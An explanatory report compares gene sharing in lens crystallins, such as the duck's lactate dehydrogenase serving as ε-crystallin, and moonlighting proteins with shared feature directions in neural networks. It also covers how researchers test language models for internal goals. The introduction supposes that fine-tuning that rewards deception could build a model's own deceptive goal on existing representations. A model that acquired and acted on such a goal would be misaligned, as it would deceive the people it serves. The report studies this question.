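# Lens crystallins, moonlighting proteins and polysemantic neurons: one structure with two functions, and whether a goal can be one of them

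## Genes, lens proteins and neural networks: the basics

A duck uses a single gene to make the same protein in its heart and in the lens of its eye. In heart muscle the protein is an enzyme, lactate dehydrogenase B, which helps break down sugar. In the lens, where it is called ε-crystallin, it makes up part of the lens material and helps bend light towards the retina. *The Gene Recruitment of Enzymes as Crystallins*, a chapter of a 1995 book by the lens biologist Graeme Wistow, calls the discovery "remarkable and unexpected". Biologists might have expected a specialised structural protein, but they found an enzyme that had worked in metabolism for hundreds of millions of years.

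Artificial neural networks also have parts that serve several purposes. A language model, a network that has learned to continue text, can write a convincing swindler only if something inside it represents what swindlers are like, and it may use the same representation when it summarises a news report about fraud. If further training rewards the model for deceiving people, could that training build a goal of the model's own on this representation while the old uses continue, much as evolution made a lens protein out of an enzyme? The duck lens protein can't answer that question, but it is a well-understood case of one structure with two functions. Because the analogy is easy to push too far, the terms on each side need exact definitions first.

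### Genes, proteins and expression

A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for making a molecule, most often a protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The order of the amino acids, called the protein's sequence, largely determines that shape and what the protein can do. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction.

*In Other Words* (2022), an introduction from the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), describes the two steps by which cells make a protein from a gene. In transcription, the cell copies the gene into messenger RNA. In translation, a ribosome, the cell's protein-building machine, reads the copy and joins amino acids in the matching order. Almost every cell in the body holds the whole genome, but each type of cell makes only the proteins it needs. Expression refers to this selective use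 of genes, meaning how much of a gene's protein a given tissue makes and when. *Gene Expression*, a definition from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), compares it to an on/off switch combined with a volume control.

Much of the control happens at the promoter, a stretch of DNA beside the gene where regulatory proteins bind. Lens cells contain a characteristic set of these regulators, including Pax6, c-Maf and Sox2. *The human crystallin gene families* (Wistow, 2012) explains that the promoters of many lens protein genes have binding sites for these regulators next to other sites that work elsewhere in the body. A mutation in the promoter can therefore increase production of the protein in the lens without changing it in the heart.

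A mutation that changes an amino acid affects the protein in every tissue that makes it, because heart cells and lens cells have the same DNA. Muscle and lens both make human αB-crystallin, for example, and Wistow lists mutations in its gene that cause a muscle disease along with cataract, a clouding of the lens. There are exceptions, because a cell can cut and rejoin the RNA copy of a gene in more than one way, producing different versions of the protein. Many rodents make a second, longer version of αA-crystallin this way. But the duck's heart enzyme and its lens protein differ only by chemical ageing at two amino acids in the lens molecules, which are much older.

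### What a lens needs

*Molecular Biology and Evolution of Crystallins* (Wistow, 1995) describes a lens as basically a curved boundary between regions of different refractive index, the measure of how strongly a material bends light. Living tissue can produce one quite simply. A layer of cells grows very long and fills with protein, which raises the cells' refractive index above that of the surrounding fluid. The centre of the lens may hold twice the protein concentration of the outer layers, and this gradient adds focusing power.

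How much protein an animal's lens needs depends on where the animal lives. In air, the cornea, the clear front of the eye, does much of the focusing, but under water it does almost none, so the lens has to make up for it. *Gene Recruitment: A Novel Mechanism in Molecular Evolution*, another chapter of the 1995 book, gives protein contents of up to 70 per cent of wet weight for the hard lenses of some aquatic species. The soft lens of a bird may contain as little as 20 per cent.

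Dissolved protein scatters light, yet the lens stays transparent with that much protein in it. X-ray measurements cited in *Age-dependent association of γ-crystallins with aged α-crystallins from old bovine lens* showed that scattering increased with protein concentration only up to about 120 milligrams per millilitre, then fell as the concentration approached that of an intact lens. Quinlan and Clark (2022), in *Insights into the biochemical and biophysical mechanisms mediating the longevity*, give concentrations of up to 600 milligrams per millilitre and attribute the transparency to short-range order. Each protein molecule sits at a fairly regular distance from its neighbours, though the pattern does not repeat over long distances as it would in a crystal, and the light waves the molecules scatter largely cancel out.

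The scattered light cancels out only while the scattering particles are smaller than about half a wavelength of visible light. If proteins form larger clumps, the lens clouds. Quinlan and Clark stress that the difference can be small, since electron micrographs and X-ray measurements of clear and opaque lens tissue look nearly alike. A slight change in how strongly protein surfaces attract each other can be enough to cloud the lens.

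The proteins also have to last. As lens cells mature, they lose their nuclei and other internal machinery, and they never replace their proteins. The cells at the centre of a human lens date from the first three months of pregnancy. As damage builds up, the share of lens protein that no longer dissolves in water grows from 1 or 2 per cent in very young lenses to nearly 40 per cent in very old ones. Quinlan and Clark point out that some old, clear lenses contain more insoluble protein than younger lenses with severe cataracts, so this share is not in itself a measure of cataract.

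Few kinds of protein also meet a further requirement, that a huge excess of them must not upset the cell's chemistry or signalling. Those that do are the crystallins. A crystallin is defined by its function, as any protein abundant enough in the lens to contribute to its transparency and refraction. Wistow's 2012 review calls this test "rather subjective". The enzyme α-enolase is plentiful in the human lens but falls short of the threshold, while in several other species it is abundant enough to count and is called τ-crystallin.

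Three classes of crystallin occur widely among vertebrates and make up most of the protein in a human lens. Biochemists first distinguished them by size. The α-crystallins form large assemblies of around 500 kilodaltons (the unit for the mass of large molecules), the β-crystallins form smaller ones of roughly 45 to 180 kilodaltons, and the γ-crystallins remain single proteins of 20 kilodaltons. Sequencing later placed the β- and γ-crystallins in one family. The α-crystallins belong to the small heat-shock proteins, which are useful in a lens because they keep damaged proteins from clumping.

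Other crystallins occur only in some lineages: δ-crystallin in birds and reptiles, ε in many birds and crocodiles, ζ in guinea pigs and camels, λ in rabbits and hares, and μ in many marsupials. *Contributions of aquatic organisms to understanding the vertebrate ocular lens* (Posner, 2026) adds the S-crystallins of squid, whose camera-like eye evolved separately from ours. Most of these proteins are metabolic enzymes or close relatives of them.

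### Neurons, directions and training

The people who build a neural network specify how it learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how such networks work internally. The basic parts are still simple. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a stored number called a weight, adds up the products and usually applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing anything negative with zero. The result is the neuron's activation.

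For example, suppose a layer of two neurons receives the inputs 2 and 1. The first neuron has the weights 1 and 1, so its activation is 2 + 1 = 3. The second has the weights 1 and −1, so its activation is 2 − 1 = 1. Together the activations form the vector (3, 1), which can be plotted as a point on a graph with one axis for each neuron.

Later parts of the network can respond to a direction on the graph paper, such as (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length one, instead of to each neuron separately. The value along that direction is the dot product of the arrow and the vector of neuron activations, which is calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results.

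0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6

On another input the activations might be (1, 2.5). The reading is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2.5, which is again 2.6, although both activations have changed considerably. If this value stood for how formal a sentence is, nobody could determine the formality from either neuron alone. A direction at right angles to the first, (0.8, −0.6), gives 1.8 on the first input and −0.7 on the second, so the two neurons can hold two separate quantities without either quantity having its own neuron. Large networks store more quantities than they have neurons, with some loss of accuracy, which is called superposition. Barez and colleagues trace the idea that a concept can be spread over many units to work by Hinton and others in 1986.

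A feature is a property that a network represents, and a feature direction is the direction along which the network encodes the feature's value. A readout is a later part of the network that uses this value. A direction with many readouts is called a shared representation.

Training sets the weights by comparing the network's output with a target and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, a method called gradient descent. Suppose a readout has the weights (0.6, 0.8) and gives 2.6 on the activations (3, 1), when it should give 3.6. The difference, output minus target, is −1. If we measure the error as half the squared difference, it is 0.5. The error's slope with respect to each weight is the difference times the activation that the weight multiplies, which gives −3 for the first weight and −1 for the second. Gradient descent moves the weights against the slope. With a step size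 of 0.05, the weights become 0.75 and 0.85, the output rises to 3.1, and the error drops to 0.125. Training a large model repeats this for billions of weights over an enormous number of examples.

The same rule also adjusts the weights that produce the activations, and those changes have wider effects. If a step moves the activations from (3, 1) to (3.6, 1.8), the readout gives the desired 3.6 with its old weights. But other readouts of those two neurons also receive the new activations. One that uses only the first neuron now gives 3.6 instead of 3. A readout along (0.8, −0.6) still gives 1.8, because the change in activations is at right angles to it.

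Fine-tuning applies this procedure to a network that already has useful weights, usually with far fewer and narrower examples. A company might take a model trained on much of the web and fine-tune it on a few thousand customer-service conversations. Gradient descent then starts from the existing weights, so every feature direction that the earlier training produced is present at the start.

### What counts as a goal

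In this report, a goal is an internal standard that a system uses to select actions, changing its means when circumstances change. A simple thermostat has no goal in this sense. It has a standard, the temperature on its dial, but only one means of meeting it, so it keeps heating even when a window is open.

Some researchers define goals by behaviour alone. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses one such definition, from Everitt and colleagues, with the example of a mouse in a maze. The mouse has the goal of reaching the cheese if we can predict its movements well by assuming that it moves optimally towards the cheese. Random movement gets the lowest score. The paper objects that what it means to intend to eat cheese is "up for negotiation". A mouse that always heads for the corner where the cheese happens to lie could be described as seeking either the cheese or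 the corner. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the more practical concern that a system with the wrong internal goal could behave well whenever good behaviour served that goal. It therefore combines behavioural tests with probes, small classifiers that look for particular information in a network's activations. The definition above includes the word "internal" for the same reason, though this makes goals harder to establish, since somebody has to find the standard inside the system.

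Psychologists first rule out habit by making the reward less appealing, because an animal that presses a lever out of habit will keep pressing anyway. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams in which animals learned to press a lever for a reward. The experimenter then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and returned the animals to the lever. Animals with only moderate training pressed less. Pressing no longer produced the reward, so they could not learn during the test that it led to something unpleasant. The change had to come from what they already knew about the lever and the reward. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports a gentler version, in which mice had 45 minutes of access to a flavoured drink before the test. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned with the lever than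 after drinking a different one.

Persistence is weaker evidence than it seems, though. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that goal-directed actions are mistaken for habits when an experimenter fails to properly reduce the outcome's value. The same mistake is possible when testing a network this way, so the change in circumstances must be relevant to the supposed goal.

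With language models, it is at least as important to distinguish having a goal from representing someone else's. A reader of a detective story can know that the butler wants the inheritance without wanting it too. A model needs the same knowledge to predict the butler's next move, and a probe that detects this knowledge shows only that the model represents the goal. The distinction is less clear when the model writes the butler's part, because the representation then shapes the output. The important question is whether the representation also steers the model outside the story, for example when the model answers a user or runs a program.

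Such steering can be tested experimentally. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a coding model lists of small tasks, such as checking for palindromes, and found 122 attention heads (components that bring information from earlier in the text to the current position) whose combined output encoded the next task. In over 90 per cent of cases, an English description drawn from this output at the indentation before the relevant line of code matched what the model then wrote. When the researchers transplanted the output from that point into a program in another language, C++, the model carried out the same task there in 96 per cent of cases but with different code, changing its means while the standard stayed constant.

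However, the standard came from the prompt. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps re-reading the task from the instructions rather than carrying it forward. Halfway through a task, they altered what the heads took from the instructions, and the model switched to a different task. Such a goal lasts only as long as the text that supplies it. A goal that training had built into the weights would have to appear even under prompts that never mention it.

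## How a metabolic enzyme becomes a lens protein

The duck's lens protein is an enzyme that the bird's ancestors were making long before any of it served as lens material. Evolution therefore started with an existing protein, much as fine-tuning starts with features that a network already has. Biologists know a good deal about how the enzyme gained its second function, but they are still partly guessing about why the change was useful.

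### Identifying ε-crystallin

Stapel, Zweers and colleagues separated the proteins of Peking duck lenses by size and found an unfamiliar one that made up about 10 per cent of the soluble protein (*ε-Crystallin, a novel avian and reptilian eye lens protein*, 1985). Neither antibody tests nor partial sequences linked it to the α-, β-, γ- or δ-crystallins, so they named it ε-crystallin.

Two years later Wistow, Mulders and de Jong (1987), in *The enzyme lactate dehydrogenase as a structural protein*, identified it as lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that converts pyruvate, a product of sugar breakdown, into lactate and back. LDH needs a helper molecule, or cofactor, called NADH, which gives up electrons in the reaction and becomes NAD+. Fragments of the duck's lens protein matched fragments of the LDH in its heart, and the lens protein had almost the full activity of the enzyme. Other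 animals' lenses contain LDH too, as most tissues do, but the duck's lens holds far more than catalysis could plausibly require.

The matching fragments could have come from two nearly identical genes, one for each tissue, produced by a recent duplication. Hendriks (1989), in *Molecular Evolution of Eye Lens Proteins*, describes how his group tested whether the duck's heart and lens use the same gene. They copied messenger RNA from duck lenses into DNA and read the sequence. Even at the two places where ageing changes the lens protein, the RNA specified the heart enzyme's amino acids.

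The group might still have picked up the heart gene's message and missed a separate lens gene. To check, they cut the duck's genome into fragments and added labelled pieces of the sequence, which stick to matching DNA. A second gene would have shown up as extra labelled fragments. The pattern fitted a single gene, as it did in the chicken, whose lens has no detectable ε-crystallin. The duck had one extra fragment with a faint signal, but it came from another part of the same gene.

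Other animals besides the duck have ε-crystallin. Chiou, Lee and colleagues (1991), in *Kinetic Comparison of Caiman e-Crystallin and Authentic Lactate Dehydrogenases of Vertebrates*, found genuine and stable LDH activity in the ε-crystallin of the caiman, a relative of the alligator. *The Gene Recruitment of Enzymes as Crystallins* reports that ε-crystallin makes up 10 to 25 per cent of the soluble lens protein in many seabirds, waterfowl and other birds that hunt in bright light, and more than 40 per cent in Anna's hummingbird. Because both birds and crocodiles have it, the chapter places its recruitment in their common ancestor, which was also the ancestor of the dinosaurs. Birds without it, such as chickens, must then have lost it later.

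### Gene sharing

In gene sharing, one gene encodes a single protein with two distinct functions, without an earlier duplication of the gene. Gene sharing arises through gene recruitment, the evolutionary step in which an existing gene gains a new role. For crystallins, this step is a large increase in the gene's expression in the lens.

Gene sharing is different from ordinary relatedness between proteins. *Multifunctional Proteins and "Gene Sharing"*, from the same 1995 book by Wistow, gives the example of haptoglobin, a blood protein that binds haemoglobin. Part of haptoglobin is related to the digestive enzyme trypsin but no longer catalyses anything, whereas the duck's ε-crystallin is still a working enzyme.

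Recruitment reverses the usual account of how new proteins evolve. The protein gains its new function first, and natural selection protects the gene throughout because the protein keeps doing its old job. The gene may duplicate later if the two functions interfere with each other. In the usual account, the gene duplicates first, by accident. One copy keeps doing the old job while the other collects mutations until it happens to become useful for something else. But mutations are much more likely to wreck an idle copy than to improve it, and the copy must also become active again in a tissue where its new function matters.

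### Other enzymes with the same history

Several other enzymes have become crystallins. Biologists knew ζ-crystallin as a guinea pig lens protein before they knew it was an enzyme, the opposite order from ε-crystallin. Its sequence resembled that of alcohol dehydrogenases, so they tested possible substrates until they found that it acts on compounds called quinones, using NADPH, a close relative of NADH.

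τ-crystallin is α-enolase, another enzyme of sugar breakdown. Wistow, Lietman, Williams and colleagues (1988), in *Tau-crystallin/alpha-enolase*, found only one gene for it in the duck, with 25 times as much of its messenger RNA in the embryonic lens as in the liver. The lens protein still works as an enzyme but much less well, probably because of chemical changes with age.

| Crystallin | Enzyme | Animals | Enzyme activity of the lens protein |
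|---|---|---|---|
| ε | Lactate dehydrogenase B | Many birds, crocodiles and caimans | Kept, almost in full in ducks |
| τ | α-Enolase | Lampreys, turtles, some other reptiles and birds | Kept, but much reduced |
| ζ | Quinone oxidoreductase | Guinea pigs and some related rodents, camels, llamas | Kept |
| η | Aldehyde dehydrogenase 1 | Elephant shrews | Kept |
| Ω | Aldehyde dehydrogenase | Scallops, octopuses | None detected |

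Only some of these crystallins are clear examples of gene sharing. Elephant shrews have a second form of aldehyde dehydrogenase 1 in the liver, so a gene duplication may have accompanied the recruitment of η-crystallin. The octopus's Ω-crystallin descends from an enzyme but has lost some of the amino acids thought to be essential for catalysis, so it no longer works as one.

Posner writes in the 2026 review that nobody has found τ-crystallin in fishes, but Wistow's 1995 chapter cites a survey that detected it in the gar, an air-breathing freshwater fish. Posner also calls the enzyme behind the scallop's Ω-crystallin an alcohol dehydrogenase, although the Ω-crystallins belong to the aldehyde dehydrogenase family.

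### The steps of recruitment

Lens cells break down sugar like other cells, so they make small amounts of many metabolic enzymes. Recruitment begins when a mutation raises the production of one of these enzymes in the lens. If the extra protein improves the lens, or at least does no harm, the mutation can spread through the population. From then on, a mutation that doesn't affect the enzyme's work in the heart can still be harmful if it makes the protein clump in the lens. The ε-crystallins of many birds carry surface changes that seem to reflect selection against clumping.

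Biologists infer this sequence by comparing living species, but they have tested parts of it. Kim and Wistow put the duck's α-enolase gene into mice. The amount of the enzyme in the mouse lens rose about sevenfold, close to the level of some individual β-crystallins, with no apparent harm. A lens can therefore tolerate a large increase in one step. The mice made more of the enzyme in all their tissues, which makes the absence of harm more impressive but also means the experiment did not reproduce recruitment, in which the increase is largely confined to the lens.

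In some species the starting amount may already be large. α-Enolase is abundant in the epithelium, the layer of cells on the front of the lens from which new lens fibres develop. It makes up 9 per cent of the protein there in adult chickens and 12 per cent in adult ducks. A lamprey's lens is so small that the epithelium accounts for much of its mass, and α-enolase makes up 13 per cent of total lens protein. In the lamprey, the enzyme may have become a crystallin with little or no further change. In a turtle, it makes up 46 per cent of the protein in the epithelium and 6.5 per cent even in the old cells at the centre of the lens.

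Once an enzyme makes up a large part of the lens, damage to its gene can affect sight. Guinea pigs with a mutation in the ζ-crystallin gene are born with cataracts. This suggests that their lenses have come to depend on the protein, although the defective version might cloud the lens by itself. Mice have clear lenses without ζ-crystallin.

### What changed in the DNA

In every known case of crystallin recruitment, lens cells build up the protein by copying its gene into RNA more often. A cell could also build up a protein by breaking it down more slowly or by making its messenger RNA last longer, but Wistow found no crystallin recruited in either way.

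The guinea pig's ζ-crystallin gene is the clearest evidence of how this can happen. It has two promoters, one for the lens and one for other tissues. The RNA copies they produce begin differently but encode the same protein. Wistow describes how his group joined the lens promoter to a reporter gene, whose product is easy to measure, and put the combination into mice. The reporter was active in the mouse lens and almost nowhere else. Mice do not use this enzyme as a crystallin, so the regulators that switched the promoter on must already have been present in their lenses. The guinea pig's ancestors therefore needed only a stretch of DNA that responded to existing regulators.

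One of those regulators is Pax6, which binds to a stretch of about 50 DNA letters in the promoter. When the researchers altered this stretch so that Pax6 could no longer bind, the promoter stopped working in the mice. Pax6 is also present in the brain, and a shortened version of the promoter was active there as well as in the lens, so the missing DNA must normally help keep the gene inactive in the brain. Cells also make two versions of Pax6, only one of which fits this site. Lens cells make mostly that version, while brain cells make about equal amounts of both.

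The promoter's origin is less certain. It has the same nine-letter sequence at each end, so it may be a mobile piece of DNA that copied or moved itself into the gene. Llamas also have an extra lens promoter in the same part of the gene, at a slightly different position. The two groups of animals are only distantly related, so they probably recruited the enzyme independently, but Wistow does not rule out a common origin.

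The mechanism in the duck's LDH gene is different. In *The mechanism of recruitment of the lactate dehydrogenase-B epsilon-crystallin gene*, Brunekreef and colleagues (1996) traced the duck promoter's higher activity in lens cells to a short region around the point where copying starts. The region contains a binding site for Sp1, a regulator present in both heart and lens cells, and mutating the site removed this difference in activity. Pax6 had looked like a good candidate here too in 1995, because ducks had more LDH-B messenger RNA than chickens in the lens, retina and pancreas, and Pax6 is present in all three. But adding extra Pax6 to cells did not change the promoter's activity.

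Sp1 alone cannot explain the difference between the tissues, because Sp1 from both bound to the site. Adding more Sp1, or similar proteins, reduced the promoter's activity by about 60 per cent in lens cells and 40 per cent in heart cells. Brunekreef and colleagues proposed that an unidentified factor links Sp1 to the machinery that copies the gene. Surplus Sp1 would reduce activity if it tied up a limited supply of that factor. They found no lens-specific element in the promoter. So nobody has identified the mutation that began the recruitment of the best-known shared crystallin.

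### Why enzymes are good candidates

A crystallin should last for years, stay dissolved and do no harm in large amounts. According to *Multifunctional Proteins and "Gene Sharing"*, it should also come from a gene that is already active in the lens or easy to switch on there. These conditions rule out many proteins. Large amounts of a protein that switches genes on would change what the cell does, and too much of a protein that builds the cell's internal skeleton could change the cell's shape. A compact, soluble enzyme that speeds up one reaction is safer.

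Bird LDH-B is also unusually stable when heated. Hendriks compared its sequence with the three-dimensional structure of the pig enzyme and found changes that would help to explain this stability. The bird enzyme has more pairs of opposite charges holding it together. It has also lost three methionines from its surface, which helps a protein last because methionine oxidises easily. But the chicken enzyme has the same features and the chicken lens contains no ε-crystallin, so stability makes an enzyme suitable for the lens but does not ensure that it is used there.

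The clarity of a lens depends on how its proteins are packed, not on any special transparency of these enzymes. Wistow remarks that it makes more sense to speak of transparent solutions than of transparent proteins.

Among vertebrates, the crystallins recruited after the move to land all seem to be metabolic enzymes or their relatives, but the pattern is less consistent in other animals. Posner cites a study of the sunburst diving beetle, whose larvae hunt with lensed, tube-shaped eyes. Researchers identified ten lens proteins in the larvae, six of which resembled proteins in the insect's outer covering. When they reduced production of one of the ten, the lens became cloudy. Enzymes are therefore good material for a lens, but other proteins can also work.

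### How an active enzyme could disturb the cell

Whether large amounts of a working enzyme upset a cell's metabolism depends partly on which step the enzyme catalyses. Suppose a pathway has two steps, and the enzymes for the first can handle 10 molecules a second while those for the second can handle 100. Ten times as much of the second enzyme would not change the pathway's output, because only 10 molecules a second reach it. Ten times as much of the first would raise the output from 10 to 100, because the first step is rate-limiting. The enzymes that have become crystallins generally catalyse steps that are not rate-limiting.

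But an enzyme can also cause trouble by binding small molecules that other enzymes need. A rough calculation shows the scale of the problem. If protein makes up 20 per cent of a soft bird lens, each litre of lens contains about 200 grams of protein. If ε-crystallin is 10 per cent of that protein, each litre contains about 20 grams of it. Stapel and colleagues put the mass of one chain at 38,000 daltons, so a mole of chains weighs 38,000 grams.

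20 ÷ 38,000 ≈ 0.0005 moles per litre

Each chain has one binding site for NADH, so the lens has about 0.5 millimoles of sites per litre. A hummingbird lens with 40 per cent ε-crystallin would have about four times as many. Cells contain many small molecules at similar or lower concentrations, so an enzyme with that many binding sites could bind much of the supply of one of them.

The guinea pig lens seems to avoid a shortage of the cofactor by containing far more of it. Rao and Zigler (1990), in *Extremely high levels of NADPH in guinea pig lens*, measured about 50 times as much NADPH there as in other lenses, more than they knew of in any other tissue. NADPH levels rose and fell with ζ-crystallin levels during development. Animals with one mutated copy of the ζ-crystallin gene had only half as much NADPH, which is strong evidence that the protein is responsible for the high levels.

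Wistow suggests that a lens cell may also be protected by carrying out the reactions it needs in a compartment separate from most of its crystallins. An enzyme present in huge amounts as lens material would then have little contact with the cell's metabolism. There is no direct evidence for this proposal.

Losing the enzyme activity can be a problem too. η-Crystallin converts retinal, a form of vitamin A, into retinoic acid, which helps control genes as the eye develops. The working enzyme consists of four chains. If the lens made large amounts of an inactive version, most of the active chains would be grouped with inactive ones, and the lens might produce too little retinoic acid. Wistow suggests this as a reason elephant shrews have kept the activity. Nobody has made such a lens to test this, but an inactive δ-crystallin lowered the activity of the related enzyme in cultured mouse cells.

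### A softer lens on land

The oldest explanation for enzyme crystallins is that they softened the lens after animals moved from water to land, about 350 million years ago. On land, the cornea could do much of the focusing, and a softer lens could change shape to focus at different distances. The γ-crystallins seem to help make the interior of a hard lens dense and dry. If an enzyme that holds a more usual amount of water filled part of the lens, the γ-crystallins would make up less of it and the lens would be softer.

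The evidence comes from comparing species. In birds, which have soft lenses, δ-crystallin has replaced the γ-crystallins of the embryonic lens. Elephant shrews also have soft lenses. In one animal, η-crystallin made up about a quarter of the lens protein and the γ-crystallins had largely disappeared. In a related species with about 10 per cent η-crystallin, they were still detectable. But the first animal may have been old, and γ-crystallins can decline with age. These comparisons fit the explanation, but they don't show that adding an enzyme to a hard lens would soften it.

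Softening is a poor explanation for ε-crystallin, because the ancestors of birds and crocodiles already had δ-crystallin and lenses adapted to life on land when they recruited LDH as a lens protein. If a benefit kept ε-crystallin in so many species for so long, it was probably not softening.

### A filter for ultraviolet light

Wistow and his colleagues proposed that the benefit came from NADH, which strongly absorbs ultraviolet light at around 340 nanometres, just beyond the violet end of human vision. Birds can see in this range, and some of their receptors are most sensitive at about 370 nanometres. Air scatters short wavelengths more than long ones, so ultraviolet light adds considerable glare to a bright sky. It also reflects off water, while little of it comes back from the fish below. A bird hunting insects overhead or fish beneath the surface might see its prey better if its lens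 removed some of this light.

The physics is plausible. NADH has a standard molar absorption coefficient of 6,220 litres per mole per centimetre at 340 nanometres. Suppose every binding site in the lens with 10 per cent ε-crystallin carried NADH, and light travelled 0.3 centimetres through it.

6,220 × 0.0005 × 0.3 ≈ 0.93

About 12 per cent of the light gets through (10 to the power of −0.93). NADH absorbs less at 370 nanometres, where the birds' receptors are most sensitive, so the filter would be weaker there. It would be weaker still if many of the sites were empty.

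*Enzyme/crystallins and extremely high pyridine nucleotide levels in the eye lens* (1991) extended the guinea pig measurements to vertebrates with other enzyme crystallins and reported very high levels of these cofactors. This supports the claim that such crystallins store cofactors in the lens, but it does not show that the stored cofactors improve a bird's sight by filtering light.

The main evidence for that part of the idea is which birds have ε-crystallin. It is found in herons, gannets, gulls, swifts and hummingbirds, which hunt over water or feed in bright light, but not in sparrows, chickens and owls, which feed on the ground or in dim light. Penguins also lack it, which Wistow explains by noting that they hunt entirely under water, where surface glare would not trouble them. However, closely related birds tend to share both their habits and their lens proteins, so a list of species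 overstates the number of independent cases.

Wistow also noticed that the pecten, a folded structure full of blood vessels that projects from the back of a bird's eye towards the lens, is more elaborately folded in the birds that feed in bright light and have ε-crystallin. If the pecten supplied the lens with material for making NADH, a bird might be able to adjust its filter to the conditions. Wistow says there is no direct evidence for this.

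Geckos provide a more independent comparison. Two groups of geckos active by day, *Phelsuma* and *Lepidodactylus*, have extra lens proteins that the nocturnal species examined lack. In *Phelsuma* the protein is glyceraldehyde 3-phosphate dehydrogenase, another enzyme of sugar breakdown. Geckos already had δ-crystallin, so softening the lens is again an unlikely reason for the addition. Brighter light could have favoured the new proteins, though not necessarily because they help filter glare. *Levels of reduced pyridine nucleotides and lens photodamage* (1992) points out that NADH and NADPH readily donate electrons, which might protect the lens from oxidation, a common factor in cataract.

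Alternatively, ε-crystallin may have no special benefit. Hendriks left open whether its patchy distribution across species reflects an advantage or whether the enzyme persists in lenses only because it is stable, packs well and does no harm. Researchers could help settle this by comparing closely related birds with and without the protein, measuring how much ultraviolet light passes through their lenses before and after removing the NADH.

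## How other proteins do two jobs

The duck's lactate dehydrogenase does its two jobs mostly in different tissues. Many other proteins do two jobs in a single cell, so something has to determine which job each molecule does. Biologists call them moonlighting proteins, after people who hold a second job. The second job often goes unnoticed for years, and researchers could similarly miss some of what one part of a neural network does.

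### What counts as moonlighting

A moonlighting protein is a single chain of amino acids with two or more distinct functions that matter to the organism. The biochemist Constance Jeffery introduced the term in 1999. In *Moonlighting proteins* (2009), she excludes gene fusions, splice variants, families of related proteins and promiscuous enzyme activity.

A gene fusion joins two genes, so the cell makes their products as one chain. The bacterium *E. coli* uses two separate enzymes for two steps in making vitamin B1. *Multiple Forms of Multifunctional Proteins in Health and Disease* (Espinosa-Cantú, Cruz-Bonilla and colleagues, 2020) describes a single protein in baker's yeast that has both activities, but each section of its chain still does one job.

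Splice variants, like the two forms of αA-crystallin in many rodents, are different products of the same gene, so the gene can have two uses without either product doing both jobs. For example, human thyroid cells use one gene to make calcitonin, a hormone that lowers blood calcium, and nerve cells use the same gene to make a different molecule that widens blood vessels.

Members of a protein family may have different functions. The duck lens contains two versions of δ-crystallin that are 94 per cent alike. Only one of them, δ2, still works as the enzyme argininosuccinate lyase, according to *MoonProt* (Mani, Chen and colleagues, 2014), which introduced a database of moonlighting proteins. δ2 is a moonlighting protein because it is both an enzyme and lens material, but its enzyme activity does not make δ1 a moonlighting protein too.

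A promiscuous enzyme acts on many different molecules at the same active site, the pocket where it catalyses reactions. Paraoxonase 1, an enzyme in human blood, breaks down several kinds of fatty compound and also some pesticides. It cannot have evolved to break down pesticides that chemists invented in the twentieth century, so this ability is not a second function in Jeffery's sense. Espinosa-Cantú and colleagues note that other researchers use "promiscuous" more broadly, to include activities that matter to the organism.

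One protein can fit several of these descriptions. The yeast enzyme Ure2 is promiscuous because it accepts a wide range of molecules. It also keeps a gene regulator called Gln3 outside the nucleus, where Gln3 cannot switch genes on. Ure2 mutants that no longer control Gln3 still work as enzymes, so Ure2 is also a moonlighting protein.

Moonlighting is also different from pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits. Untreated phenylketonuria can cause intellectual disability, behavioural problems and unusual physical traits, all of which follow from the loss of a single catalytic activity, that of phenylalanine hydroxylase. Someone who only counted the symptoms could wrongly conclude that the enzyme had several functions.

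Biologists sometimes use "gene sharing", the older term from research on crystallins, as a synonym for "moonlighting". Strictly, though, gene sharing means that the protein gained its second function without an earlier duplication of its gene, while a protein moonlights if it has two functions now, whatever its history. If the gene for the elephant shrew's η-crystallin was duplicated before the protein was recruited to the lens, the protein moonlights but is not a case of gene sharing.

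Chapple and Brun (2015), in *Redefining protein moonlighting*, argue that moonlighting proteins are interesting because their functions are unrelated, and propose a looser definition than Jeffery's. Jeffery's original list also excluded proteins whose chemical modifications vary after the cell has made them, but Cedano, Huerta and colleagues (2025), in *Moonlighting Proteins*, include such modifications among the ordinary ways a moonlighting protein changes jobs.

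### What selects the function

Some proteins need no switch between their two jobs. Lactate dehydrogenase in the duck's lens helps bend light whether or not it is also converting pyruvate. Other proteins switch jobs, often depending on where they are. Cytochrome c carries electrons inside mitochondria, the compartments that supply most of a cell's energy. When damaged mitochondria release it into the surrounding fluid, the cytosol, it binds to a protein called Apaf-1 and starts the cell's self-destruction. Cedano and colleagues observe that the cell needs no separate sensor for this kind of damage, because cytochrome c reaches the cytosol only when something has gone wrong.

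A protein's function can also depend on the tissue it is in, as with the crystallins, and on what it binds to. Thioredoxin protects *E. coli* against oxidation. When the virus T7 infects the bacterium, thioredoxin attaches to the virus's DNA-copying enzyme and helps it stay on the DNA. Huberts and van der Klei (2010), in a review also called *Moonlighting proteins*, count this as a second function, though that is questionable because the attachment benefits only the virus. The human protein ACE2 raises a similar question because the virus that causes COVID-19 uses it to enter cells. *MoonProt 3.0* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) attributes that role to the virus's protein, but still counts ACE2 as a moonlighting protein because it both cuts a hormone and helps another protein reach the cell surface.

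A protein may also have the right shape for a second function long before it has the partner that function requires. The ribosomal protein S10 also regulates transcription in *E. coli*. Cedano and colleagues found the part that does this in related proteins from nine other microbes, though not all of those proteins are known to regulate transcription. They suggest the second function appears only in lineages where a suitable partner has evolved.

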